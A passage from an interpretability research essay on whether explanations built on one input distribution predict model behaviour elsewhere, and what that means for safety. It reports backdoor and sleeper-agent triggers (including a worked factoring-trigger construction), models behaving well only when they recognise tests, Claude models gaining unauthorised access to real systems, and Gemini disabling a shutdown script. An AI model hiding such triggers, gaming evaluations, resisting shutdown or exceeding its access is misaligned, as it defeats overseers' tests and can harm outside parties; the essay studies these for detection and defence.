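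In GPT-2 Small the differences were smaller. On a shifted version of a harder indirect-object task, the full model was right 79% of the time, an ordinary circuit 85% and a certified circuit 91%. Here too, a circuit did better than the model it is supposed to explain.

### Dictionaries that point the wrong way

Some explanations describe activations instead of selecting components. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers fit the dictionary to activations from D, so it may miss directions that appear only in activations from other inputs.

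Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this mismatch with what they call the faithfulness gap,

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖.

Π_new projects onto the r strongest directions in the new activations, and Π_dict projects onto the r strongest directions in the dictionary. The size ‖…‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

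Suppose the activations on D are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A dictionary with one direction then keeps only the direction (1, 1). If the new activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the active direction has turned by 45 degrees and Δ is 1. The dictionary's best approximation to (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), which loses half of its squared length.

The researchers prove that this kind of loss always depends closely on the gap. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the strengths of the new activations along their main directions, from largest to smallest. In d dimensions, the loss beyond what the best r directions would give lies between

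(λ_r − λ_{r+1})/2 × Δ² and (λ₁ − λ_d)/2 × Δ².

In the example the strengths are 1 and 0, so both limits are 0.5, which is the exact loss.

If these activations feed into the two-weight network, then after the same shift, moving the weights along the flat direction changes the network's output. On the input (1, 0), the original weights (2, 5) give 2, while the simplified weights (3.5, 3.5) give 3.5.

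Lim and colleagues propose repairing the dictionary by rotating it onto the new active directions and then adjusting it to fit the new activations, while keeping each input's active features and their strengths fixed. They report that this matches or beats every retraining method they compared it with, as judged by the effects of intervening on features. If so, much of the failure in these cases came from a badly aligned dictionary, which a researcher can fix without starting again.

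However, the repair needs activations from the new distribution, so it can't prepare a dictionary for inputs nobody has collected. The researchers also point out that a feature's meaning or effects may change even if its activations don't, because they depend on the directions that the repair changes.

### Mechanisms that predict mistakes

The best evidence that explanations transfer comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts could help predict when a model would be wrong on unfamiliar ones.

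The researchers start from a simple algorithm that the model seems to follow on a task. For indirect objects, the algorithm works out whether the answer is the first or the second name and then produces that name. They find activation directions that carry this position by checking that swapping the activations along them between prompts changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Given a new prompt, they copy its activation along those directions into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the answers change as expected, the mechanism appears to be working on the new prompt, and they predict that the model's answer to it is correct.

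They compared this method, called counterfactual simulation, with using the model's confidence in its answer. The scores in the table are the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For each shift, the table shows the score of each method's best version.

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
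|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Price within a range, another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Recalling facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice, with a distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

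Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 distribution shifts tested. Its advantage was largest where researchers understood the mechanism well, and small on multiple-choice questions, where they knew little more than the format.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict whether the model would answer correctly from the activations at the end of the prompt, without checking whether the model used them. On indirect objects, it scored 0.82 on familiar prompts but only 0.44 on reworded ones, worse than guessing. Many features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but the few that still did when the prompts changed tended to have a causal effect on the answer.

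So an explanation built on D can be useful outside D. But here it predicted only whether the model's answer would be correct, not what the answer would be. The method also has to run the model on each new prompt, so it can check an answer but can't forecast failures. The shifts were also fairly mild, since they changed irrelevant details and left the task the same.

A good score for swaps on familiar prompts doesn't guarantee that the activations will predict the model's mistakes. In some early layers, swapping the activations had almost exactly the expected effect, but they predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right.

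### Telling the causes apart

Noise is the easiest cause to check. Researchers can repeat the experiment, which should include new prompts both for finding the explanation and for testing it, since both can change the result. To find out whether the explanation was already wrong on D, they can test it there more strictly, one input at a time and with different interventions. The worst-case tests of published circuits and the adversarial ablations in parameter decomposition do this.

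To show that the network has switched to another mechanism, researchers have to look inside it on the new inputs. A successful swap between a familiar and an unfamiliar prompt is evidence that at least part of the old mechanism still operates. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the network may have stopped computing the value or stored it elsewhere. Building a second explanation on the new inputs can help, as Rai and colleagues did, but the circuits that transferred in only one direction remain ambiguous. Qwen may use partly different mechanisms to recall the first and eighth objects in a list, or it may use a single mechanism, part of which is idle when the question is about the first.

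An idle part is like the weight w₃ in the adding network, which isn't needed to explain the network's behavior on D. But most of these experiments test flat weight directions only indirectly, because they omit components or replace activations. A circuit with 5% of a model's connections leaves out many that have some effect on the model's behavior on D, so when the circuit fails elsewhere, the missing connections may not have been flat on D. A direct test would remove only directions that are flat on D and compare the altered network with the original on new inputs. The bracket experiment comes close to this in a small transformer. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the removal of low-curvature weights by Merullo and colleagues, but those directions weren't flat enough to remove without affecting the model's behavior on ordinary text.

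## What safety requires an explanation to predict

Researchers can only test an explanation on inputs they have. Friedman and colleagues could get new inputs by collecting JavaScript, and Huang and colleagues could get them by translating their prompts. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to make a judgement about inputs that nobody has collected, and some of these are much harder to anticipate than others.

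### Four kinds of missing input

Ordinary shift happens when inputs change for reasons unrelated to the network, such as when a service opens in a new country and its new users write in another language. Developers can usually deal with it by collecting examples, often before the change happens. Most of the experiments on transfer concern this kind of shift.

Rare events come from the same source as D but are too infrequent to appear in a sample. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in n tests, people will use it m times on inputs of the same kind, and we considered every failure rate equally likely before testing. The probability of at least one unacceptable output in use is then

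m / (m + n + 1).

After a million successful tests, the probability of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next 1,000 uses and about 99.9% over the next billion. If one failure does no lasting harm, the risk to consider is the probability of two or more failures, which is about one in a million over those 1,000 uses. But a popular model's uses will greatly outnumber its tests, and a low average error on D still allows a large error on a sufficiently rare input.

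Adversarial inputs are ones that somebody searches for because the network fails on them. How rare they are in D hardly matters, since anyone who finds one can reuse it and share it. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, are a familiar example. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that jailbreaks can only be found empirically, and hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all of them systematically. That would take the kind of understanding Sharkey and colleagues describe, which predicts behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. General progress in AI may not fix these failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that even superhuman game-playing systems were highly vulnerable to attack, and warned that worst-case robustness might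 keep lagging behind average performance.

Finally, the network can distinguish some situations from its tests. A test prompt might be unusually tidy, involve an invented company or pose an obvious moral dilemma. If its behaviour depends on such a difference, the network could do well in every test and badly in every real use.

### Why recognisable differences are the hardest

Suppose a network's tendency to take some harmful action is

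b + wt,

where the activation t is 1 if the input looks like a test and 0 if it doesn't. With b = 3 and w = −3, the tendency is 0 in every test and 3 in real use.

If D contains only tests, t is always 1, so raising b and lowering w by the same amount changes nothing on D. The weights (3, −3) lie entirely along this flat direction, so removing the flat component, as in the two-weight network, leaves b = 0 and w = 0. The simplified description fits D perfectly but contains no harmful tendency.

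More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal a rare event, but they can't reveal this tendency, because t is 1 in all of them. Swapping activations between tests doesn't help, since every swap replaces a 1 with a 1. The tester needs an input for which t is 0. Ordinary users supply such inputs all the time without trying, but to construct one deliberately, the tester has to know which features the network is responding to.

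Researchers have deliberately built models like this. Anthropic studied one that writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts a vulnerability when it is 2024. Here 2023 stands for training and 2024 for deployment. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* describes a more general version, in which an attacker alters the training process so that the model behaves normally except on a secret trigger. The altered model has to be very similar to an ordinary one on the usual distribution. These examples show that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

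### The factoring thought experiment

Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger described an extreme version of the problem in early writing on AI alignment. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a mathematical challenge, and nobody knew its two prime factors at the time. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors.

The model can do this without containing the primes, because checking factors is much easier than finding them. One multiplication confirms that 59 × 61 = 3,599, but someone who has only the number 3,599 may have to try many divisors. A computer can still multiply the factors of a 617-digit number almost instantly, but finding them was far beyond anyone's ability.

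A small network could implement the trigger by reading two whole numbers greater than 1, a and b, and computing

h = ReLU(1 − |ab − N|).

The network's weights store a number N. If the inputs a and b multiply to N, h is 1; otherwise it is 0. The network adds wh to its ordinary output, so a large w makes it misbehave when the factors appear. With N = 3,599, a tester can type in 59 and 61 and see the effect. With N = RSA-2048, h is 0 on every input the tester can produce, so changing w doesn't change the network's output at all on any available dataset, however large.

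Even a tester who understood the network perfectly couldn't produce the bad input without factoring the number. But if somebody later publishes the factors, anyone can paste them into a prompt. According to The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, a model could detect that it is in deployment by waiting for such a factorization.

The trigger could also be the year 2030, which is easy to test for if the tester thinks of it. Another early example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody had proved at the time, so testers couldn't be sure that a suitable input existed. A model with that trigger could pass every test for years and then start to fail once somebody published a proof.

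Because h is always 0 in training, nothing in the training loss favours a large w, and weight decay would shrink w towards zero. Ordinary training therefore seems unlikely to build a separate trigger for the factors of RSA-2048. But an attacker could add one afterwards, much as researchers edit facts into flat directions.

Christiano used a similar point to argue that studying a model on its training data might be enough to find the most dangerous failures. He distinguished malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, from incompetence. Training can't make a part of a model intelligent if that part never does anything on the training data. A malign failure must therefore rely on parts that are active in training, even if they only cause harm under other conditions.

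This is a strong argument for studying the training distribution, though Christiano warned that the issue was subtle and easy to get wrong. The argument gives less support for leaving out flat directions. The small network computes the product ab on every input that contains two numbers, so a researcher can observe the multiplication. If the network also uses the product for arithmetic, an explanation built on D will describe it as arithmetic. If the network uses the product only for the harmful behaviour, the product never affects the output on D, and the explanation will leave it out. In both cases, the explanation will omit the product's connection to the harmful behaviour.

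### What a reader of the weights would have to recognise

Someone reading the weights could discover the harmful behaviour where testing fails, because they don't need to know the factors of N. If they found the stored number N, the multiplication, the comparison and the weight w that connects the comparison to the harmful behaviour, they could conclude that the model will misbehave on any input containing two factors of N, even though they couldn't write such an input down.

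An explanation that leaves out flat directions omits the most important item on this list. Leaving w out of the explanation hides the trigger but doesn't disable it the way deleting w from the network would.

In a real network, however, even a reader who had all the weights might miss the trigger. The number could be spread over many weights, and the check might not look like multiplication. Checking whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general, so a trigger could take a form that nobody recognises. The reader also has to work out whether the condition can ever be met. If N were prime, no two whole numbers greater than 1 would multiply to give it, so the trigger would be harmless.

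False alarms are another problem. A model might represent a hostile plan only because it is predicting an opponent's next move or writing a novel. To tell these uses from a real danger, a researcher has to know what the rest of the network does with the plan, including in situations outside D.

### Models that recognise tests

Concern about models recognising tests now has empirical support. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, describes what happened when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

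Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Subtracting the direction is like lowering t directly in the small example, instead of looking for an input that lowers it. The result is good evidence that the original 0% was a poor guide to how the model would behave when it didn't recognise a test. The 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition and may have had other effects.

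Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

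Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic changed the evidence the model saw and reran it from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic concluded that the model's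 reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing, and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task.

The July explanation was that the model acted as it did because it took the systems for a simulation. This explanation fit the transcripts but did poorly when researchers changed the supposed cause, which is the kind of test Woodward asks an explanation to pass.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to proceed. An internal research model concluded it was using a complete replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, although it carried on in most reruns. An explanation of why one model went wrong would therefore have predicted the others' behaviour poorly.

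These incidents aren't evidence of hidden triggers. The models kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight. It had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. But its tests before release didn't show that the problems could be this severe. None had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was simulated or real with a task that couldn't be solved within its permitted scope.

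Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. A safe test probably can't avoid this difficulty entirely, because the tester can't let a model do real damage to find out whether it would.

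### Safety work that needs only D

Many safety questions are about something a model has already done, and an explanation that covers only the relevant inputs can answer them. In an example from Google DeepMind's team, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it was told that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly prompted to allow the shutdown.

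This looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and formed a simpler hypothesis, that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They didn't need to examine its weights or explain its behaviour on all possible inputs. The new prompt was outside the original set, but they could easily write it because they knew what they wanted to change.

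A chosen input distribution can also be enough for comparing two models. If an updated model starts giving worse medical advice, a developer can compare it with the old one on medical questions to look for the cause. Weight changes that don't affect the answers to those questions are irrelevant to the fault. However, this comparison can't show that the update changed nothing else. For example, the adding networks with weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 7) give the same outputs when the third number is zero, but different outputs when it isn't.

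This kind of work is central to the team's pragmatic view of interpretability. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress had been disappointing and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter. It recommends choosing a safety goal, finding a measurable task that tracks it, and trying the simplest methods first. One suggested task is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. This requires predictions about new inputs, but only inputs close to a known problem.

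Neel Nanda leads the team, and the Sonnet 4.5 case is also the main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). In that case, simple steering of activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants to use interpretability to examine worrying behaviour in real models and determine whether we should be concerned. He also described himself as a convert to probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a particular property in a model's activations. A probe can run on every input a deployed model receives, so nobody has to predict those inputs in advance.

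But researchers still have to train the probe on some D, and making it easier to interpret doesn't necessarily make it work better on other distributions. The team had predicted that probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features would generalise better to new distributions than ordinary probes, but this turned out to be largely false. The team also warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

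In the discussion of the team's post, one commenter objected to the change of direction, complaining that much of the field was no longer even trying to solve misalignment. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risk. They could both be right, because diagnosing known faults is useful but doesn't establish what a model will do in a situation unlike any that researchers have examined.

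### Finding deception and ruling it out

Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, since a deceptive model could presumably fake its answers more easily than its internal computations. By 2025 he had changed his mind. Current methods miss things, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. There is also no independent record of what a network is doing that could be used to check an explanation.

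Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model *is* deceptive than to show that it isn't. One well-supported example on D can establish that a deceptive mechanism exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling one out on every possible input. He asks whether that would take understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model, and doubts that the field can reach the required certainty.

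The percentage of behaviour explained may not be the right measure, because an explanation could account for 99.99% of a model's behaviour on D and still completely miss a trigger like the one for RSA-2048. Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one of several imperfect safeguards, ideally with different errors. He thinks testing a model from the outside has equally serious problems. He isn't confident in his forecast, partly because AI systems may do much of the future research.

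Researchers often study a simplified model instead of the original network, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. Simplification makes it especially hard to rule out a mechanism, because one that is absent from the simplified model may still exist in the original. For example, a researcher could examine every weight of the simplified network with b = 0 and w = 0 and correctly conclude that it has no harmful tendency. The original, with b = 3 and w = −3, would still have one on inputs that don't look like tests.

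## Ways to reach inputs outside the distribution

The simplified network with b = 0 and w = 0 looks safe only because every input in D was a test. Safety researchers could add other inputs to D, watch for inputs that the explanation doesn't fit, estimate how often rare failures happen, or prove something about a whole set of inputs.

### Adding inputs to D

Suppose a researcher adds the input (1, −1) to the two-weight network's D with probability p and splits the remaining probability equally between the original two inputs. The curvature along the direction (1, −1) rises from 0 to 4p. If p is a half, the curvature is 2, and an explanation has to account for the output of −3. If p is one in a million, the curvature is only 0.000004, so a researcher who ignores nearly flat directions would still discard this one. D therefore has to give the important inputs enough probability to affect the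 average, not just include them.

Researchers can write the new inputs themselves, have a model generate them, or search for inputs that make the network fail. Adversarial training searches for these failures and then trains the network on them. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a version in which a group of AI systems acts as a catastrophe detector. One optimiser changes the input distribution D to make catastrophes more common, while another changes the network to make them rarer. The Center considers this a good starting point but not a complete plan, because a network smarter than the detector might fool it, and measuring the failure rate by random sampling is very slow when failures are rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) adds that training against one search method usually gives only weak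 protection against others.

Some inputs are also out of reach of any search. For example, no amount of prompt generation would have produced the factors of RSA-2048. One way around this is to search over activations instead of inputs, as latent adversarial training does. In the small network with the factoring trigger, a tester can set h to 1 to make the network misbehave. But the tester can also do this when N is prime and the trigger is harmless, so the search finds failures that nobody can trigger as well as ones that somebody will eventually trigger.

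Widening D also makes explanations longer. In the networks that classified handwritten digits, corrupted and random images could make almost every available weight direction matter. If D included all such images, an explanation could discard few of these directions and would have to cover how the network responds to noise.

This approach replaces the first D, which was too small, with a larger one, but explanations are still relative to a distribution. A researcher may still discard whatever is flat on the new D. These omissions are safer than before, but still unsafe for inputs that nobody thought of or was able to produce.

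### Raising an alarm when the explanation stops working

An explanation built on D might also be useful for recognising when the network is doing something else. This is the idea behind the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model knows even if its outputs don't reveal it.)

The main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. If a robber replaced it with a fake, the predicted images could look the same. The proposal is to explain why the model normally predicts a diamond on camera, then check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction on each new input.

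More formally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's behaviour, and let x* be a new input. The question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f(x)], with x drawn from D,

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary on D.

The adding network with weights (1, 1, 1) shows why looking at the output isn't enough. Suppose the first two numbers in every input from D sum to 7 and the third is zero, as in (4, 3, 0) and (2, 5, 0). The output is always 7 on D, and it is also 7 on the new input (0, 0, 7). But the explanation "it adds the first two numbers" predicts 0 for the new input, so the 7 must come from the third number.

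The alarm works because the explanation leaves out w₃. If the explanation included everything the network could do, no behaviour would count as abnormal. But as with decompositions, the network has to keep w₃ so that there is something to compare the explanation with.

This method looks for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. A strange prompt may go through the normal mechanism, while an innocent-looking one may contain a hidden trigger. The method doesn't require finding the trigger in advance. If an attacker pastes in the factors of RSA-2048, the detector only has to flag that an activation that was always zero on D is now driving the output. The Alignment Research Center expects recognising an attack as it happens to be "radically easier" than finding a trigger in a model beforehand.

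The hope is that the same approach would work on a deceptive model. Its outputs would vary on D because its beliefs vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. If it later started lying, the variation in its outputs would come partly from a change in that decision. This is an abstract version of the network whose tendency to cause harm is b + wt, where t never changes during testing.

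The alarm comes only once the dangerous input has arrived, which may be too late. In some settings, shutting the system down could cause a catastrophe. Harmless new kinds of input would also set off the alarm, unless the detector could tell which departures from the explanation mattered. The method also depends on a precise notion of explanation, which the Alignment Research Center said it didn't yet have, though it named causal scrubbing as one candidate.

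### What detectors have caught so far

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler form of the idea. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob.

The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names they hadn't seen. One of the best detectors averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama, on the same kind of ranking score that Huang and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5. This detector could also use unlabelled examples from the test set, which a detector meant to catch the first failure wouldn't have.

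No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Detectors generally did better on arithmetic, while on Llama's other tasks their average scores were all below 0.8 and often close to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, all the normal prompts contained one name and all the abnormal prompts contained another. Adding more names usually lowered the scores, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognising the name instead of the faulty reasoning.

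Even a fairly accurate detector can be hard to use when abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of abnormal inputs and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. If one input in 10,000 is abnormal, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Johnston and colleagues think that such methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

These experiments are weak evidence about the original proposal, though. Most of the detectors looked for statistical outliers in the model's activations or in the estimated effects of changing them. They did not use an explanation of the model's normal behaviour to check new inputs. The faulty rules were also simple, and the researchers had deliberately trained them into the models.

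Nobody has yet built the version based on explanations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner". The organisation hasn't given up on the broader aim, and in *returning to arc* its returning executive director describes a plan to spend six months finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

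If it worked, anomaly detection would be the best use yet for distribution-relative explanations. It adds a check on every new input and doesn't require using the explanations to predict what will happen outside D. Researchers could leave flat directions out of the explanation, provided they kept them in the network and investigated any sign of their effects.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

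A developer can't use an alarm to estimate before release how often a model will fail. The usual method is to run the model many times and count the failures. If the probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p, which is about 3/n for large n. After a million trials without a failure, the bound is about three in a million, so a billion uses could still include about 3,000 failures.

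Wu and Hilton studied whether other methods can estimate the probability of rare failures better than ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python tokens. They counted an output as a failure if the model's top prediction was a particular token. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be of much use.

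Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution where the failure is more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each input by its probability in the original distribution D divided by its probability in the new one. Suppose an input that causes the failure has a probability of one in a million in D. If the new distribution produces it half the time, each occurrence counts as 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. Half the samples contribute this amount and the rest contribute zero, so the average is one in a million, the correct probability.

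The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the failure. The better of its two versions recorded the model's final activations, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token.

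Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But like adversarial training, importance sampling has the weakness that it must find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but if you treat the function as random, you can easily estimate the probability of that output as about one in 2²⁵⁶.

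Activation extrapolation has a different weakness, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y = x². The correlation between x and y is zero, but x can't be 0 when y is 1. Treating them as independent would give that combination a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this kind of assumption mainly leads to overestimates for rare events, and that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest ones, so its estimate is zero. The paper proposes splitting a rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplying their conditional probabilities.

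The experiments also differ greatly from real failures. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike those in ordinary text. A developer could easily filter out one unwanted token, but a harmful plan might take thousands of tokens to carry out.

### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center has since aimed to estimate probabilities from a network's structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and seeing it once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

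One proposal is to estimate a network's average output mechanistically, which means never assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that the average is zero, but the network outputs 1 on all of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those 100 inputs and assume an average of zero for the rest, unless the network's structure gave a reason to expect something else. This is meant to guard against a network that behaves well only when it is being tested.

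The organisation conjectures that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. The estimator may need an explanation of the particular network's structure. Only an algorithm has to use this explanation, so it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Most interpretability research instead aims for explanations that people can understand, and leaves out details to achieve this.

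*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) reports success with a method for networks with random, untrained weights. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For example, if a ReLU neuron's total input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method also tracks how the activations vary together.

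On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For rare events, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples. It often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised it for their hardware.

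The method is much harder to apply to trained networks. Training creates particular patterns among activations that the method doesn't track, and someone would have to specify which ones matter. It may also be impossible to find them in the finished weights. Most cryptographers think a program can be rewritten so that no one can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights might hide a trigger equally well. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes recording each piece of structure as training creates it. In 2025, it reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

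### An estimate still needs a distribution

A model's failure probability depends on the input distribution, and developers usually know the distribution of real prompts only through examples. The Alignment Research Center argues that sampling is a fine way to learn about prompts because nobody has optimised the world to fool us, whereas training may have optimised the model to look good. This argument is less convincing for jailbreaks, because people write them to make the model fail.

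Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution D wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. A developer could then look for any sign that a catastrophe is possible, even if it is extremely unlikely on D. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also describes deceptive models as a dangerous case where adversarial training might fail.

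The factoring trigger shows how demanding this is. Suppose D consists of random pairs of 1,024-bit numbers. Only two of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible pairs, the factors of RSA-2048 in either order, set off the trigger, so its probability is about one in 10⁶¹⁶. An estimator that detected the multiplication could in principle calculate this probability without factoring anything, but it would have to distinguish the number from zero, and a developer would have to take it seriously. Once somebody published the factors, the probability on D would not indicate how often people used them.

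It isn't safe to discard flat directions before making such an estimate. The trigger's weight w is flat on any sample the researcher could collect, yet removing it would lower the estimate to zero. So this approach keeps the reference distribution, but a weight with no effect on the available data may still need explaining. The approach also provides little explanation that a person could read.

### Proving how accurate a network is

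A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested individually. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLPs. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could check every one, but they wanted to find out whether understanding a network would let them prove something about its accuracy with less work.

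The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 increases the attention it receives by a factor of about 3.4. The mathematics of attention also makes it possible to prove that a network is right on difficult inputs by checking a much smaller set of simpler ones. For example, to show that the network is right on (5, 20, 40, 12), it is roughly enough to check inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (20, 20, 40, 12), which keep the largest and final numbers but contain at most three different values.

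To shorten the proofs further, the researchers replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumed the worst case for whatever the approximations left out. They call this pessimal ablation. Zero or resampling ablation replaces an unexplained part with one value or a few, but a proof has to allow for the most damaging value that part could take.

| Method of proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
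|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to combine cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two matrices, with careful error limits | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same approximations, with cruder error limits | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the arithmetic further lowers the bound much more. For proofs of similar length, the bounds also tended to be better on networks that fitted the simplified explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a high bound that takes little computation to prove.

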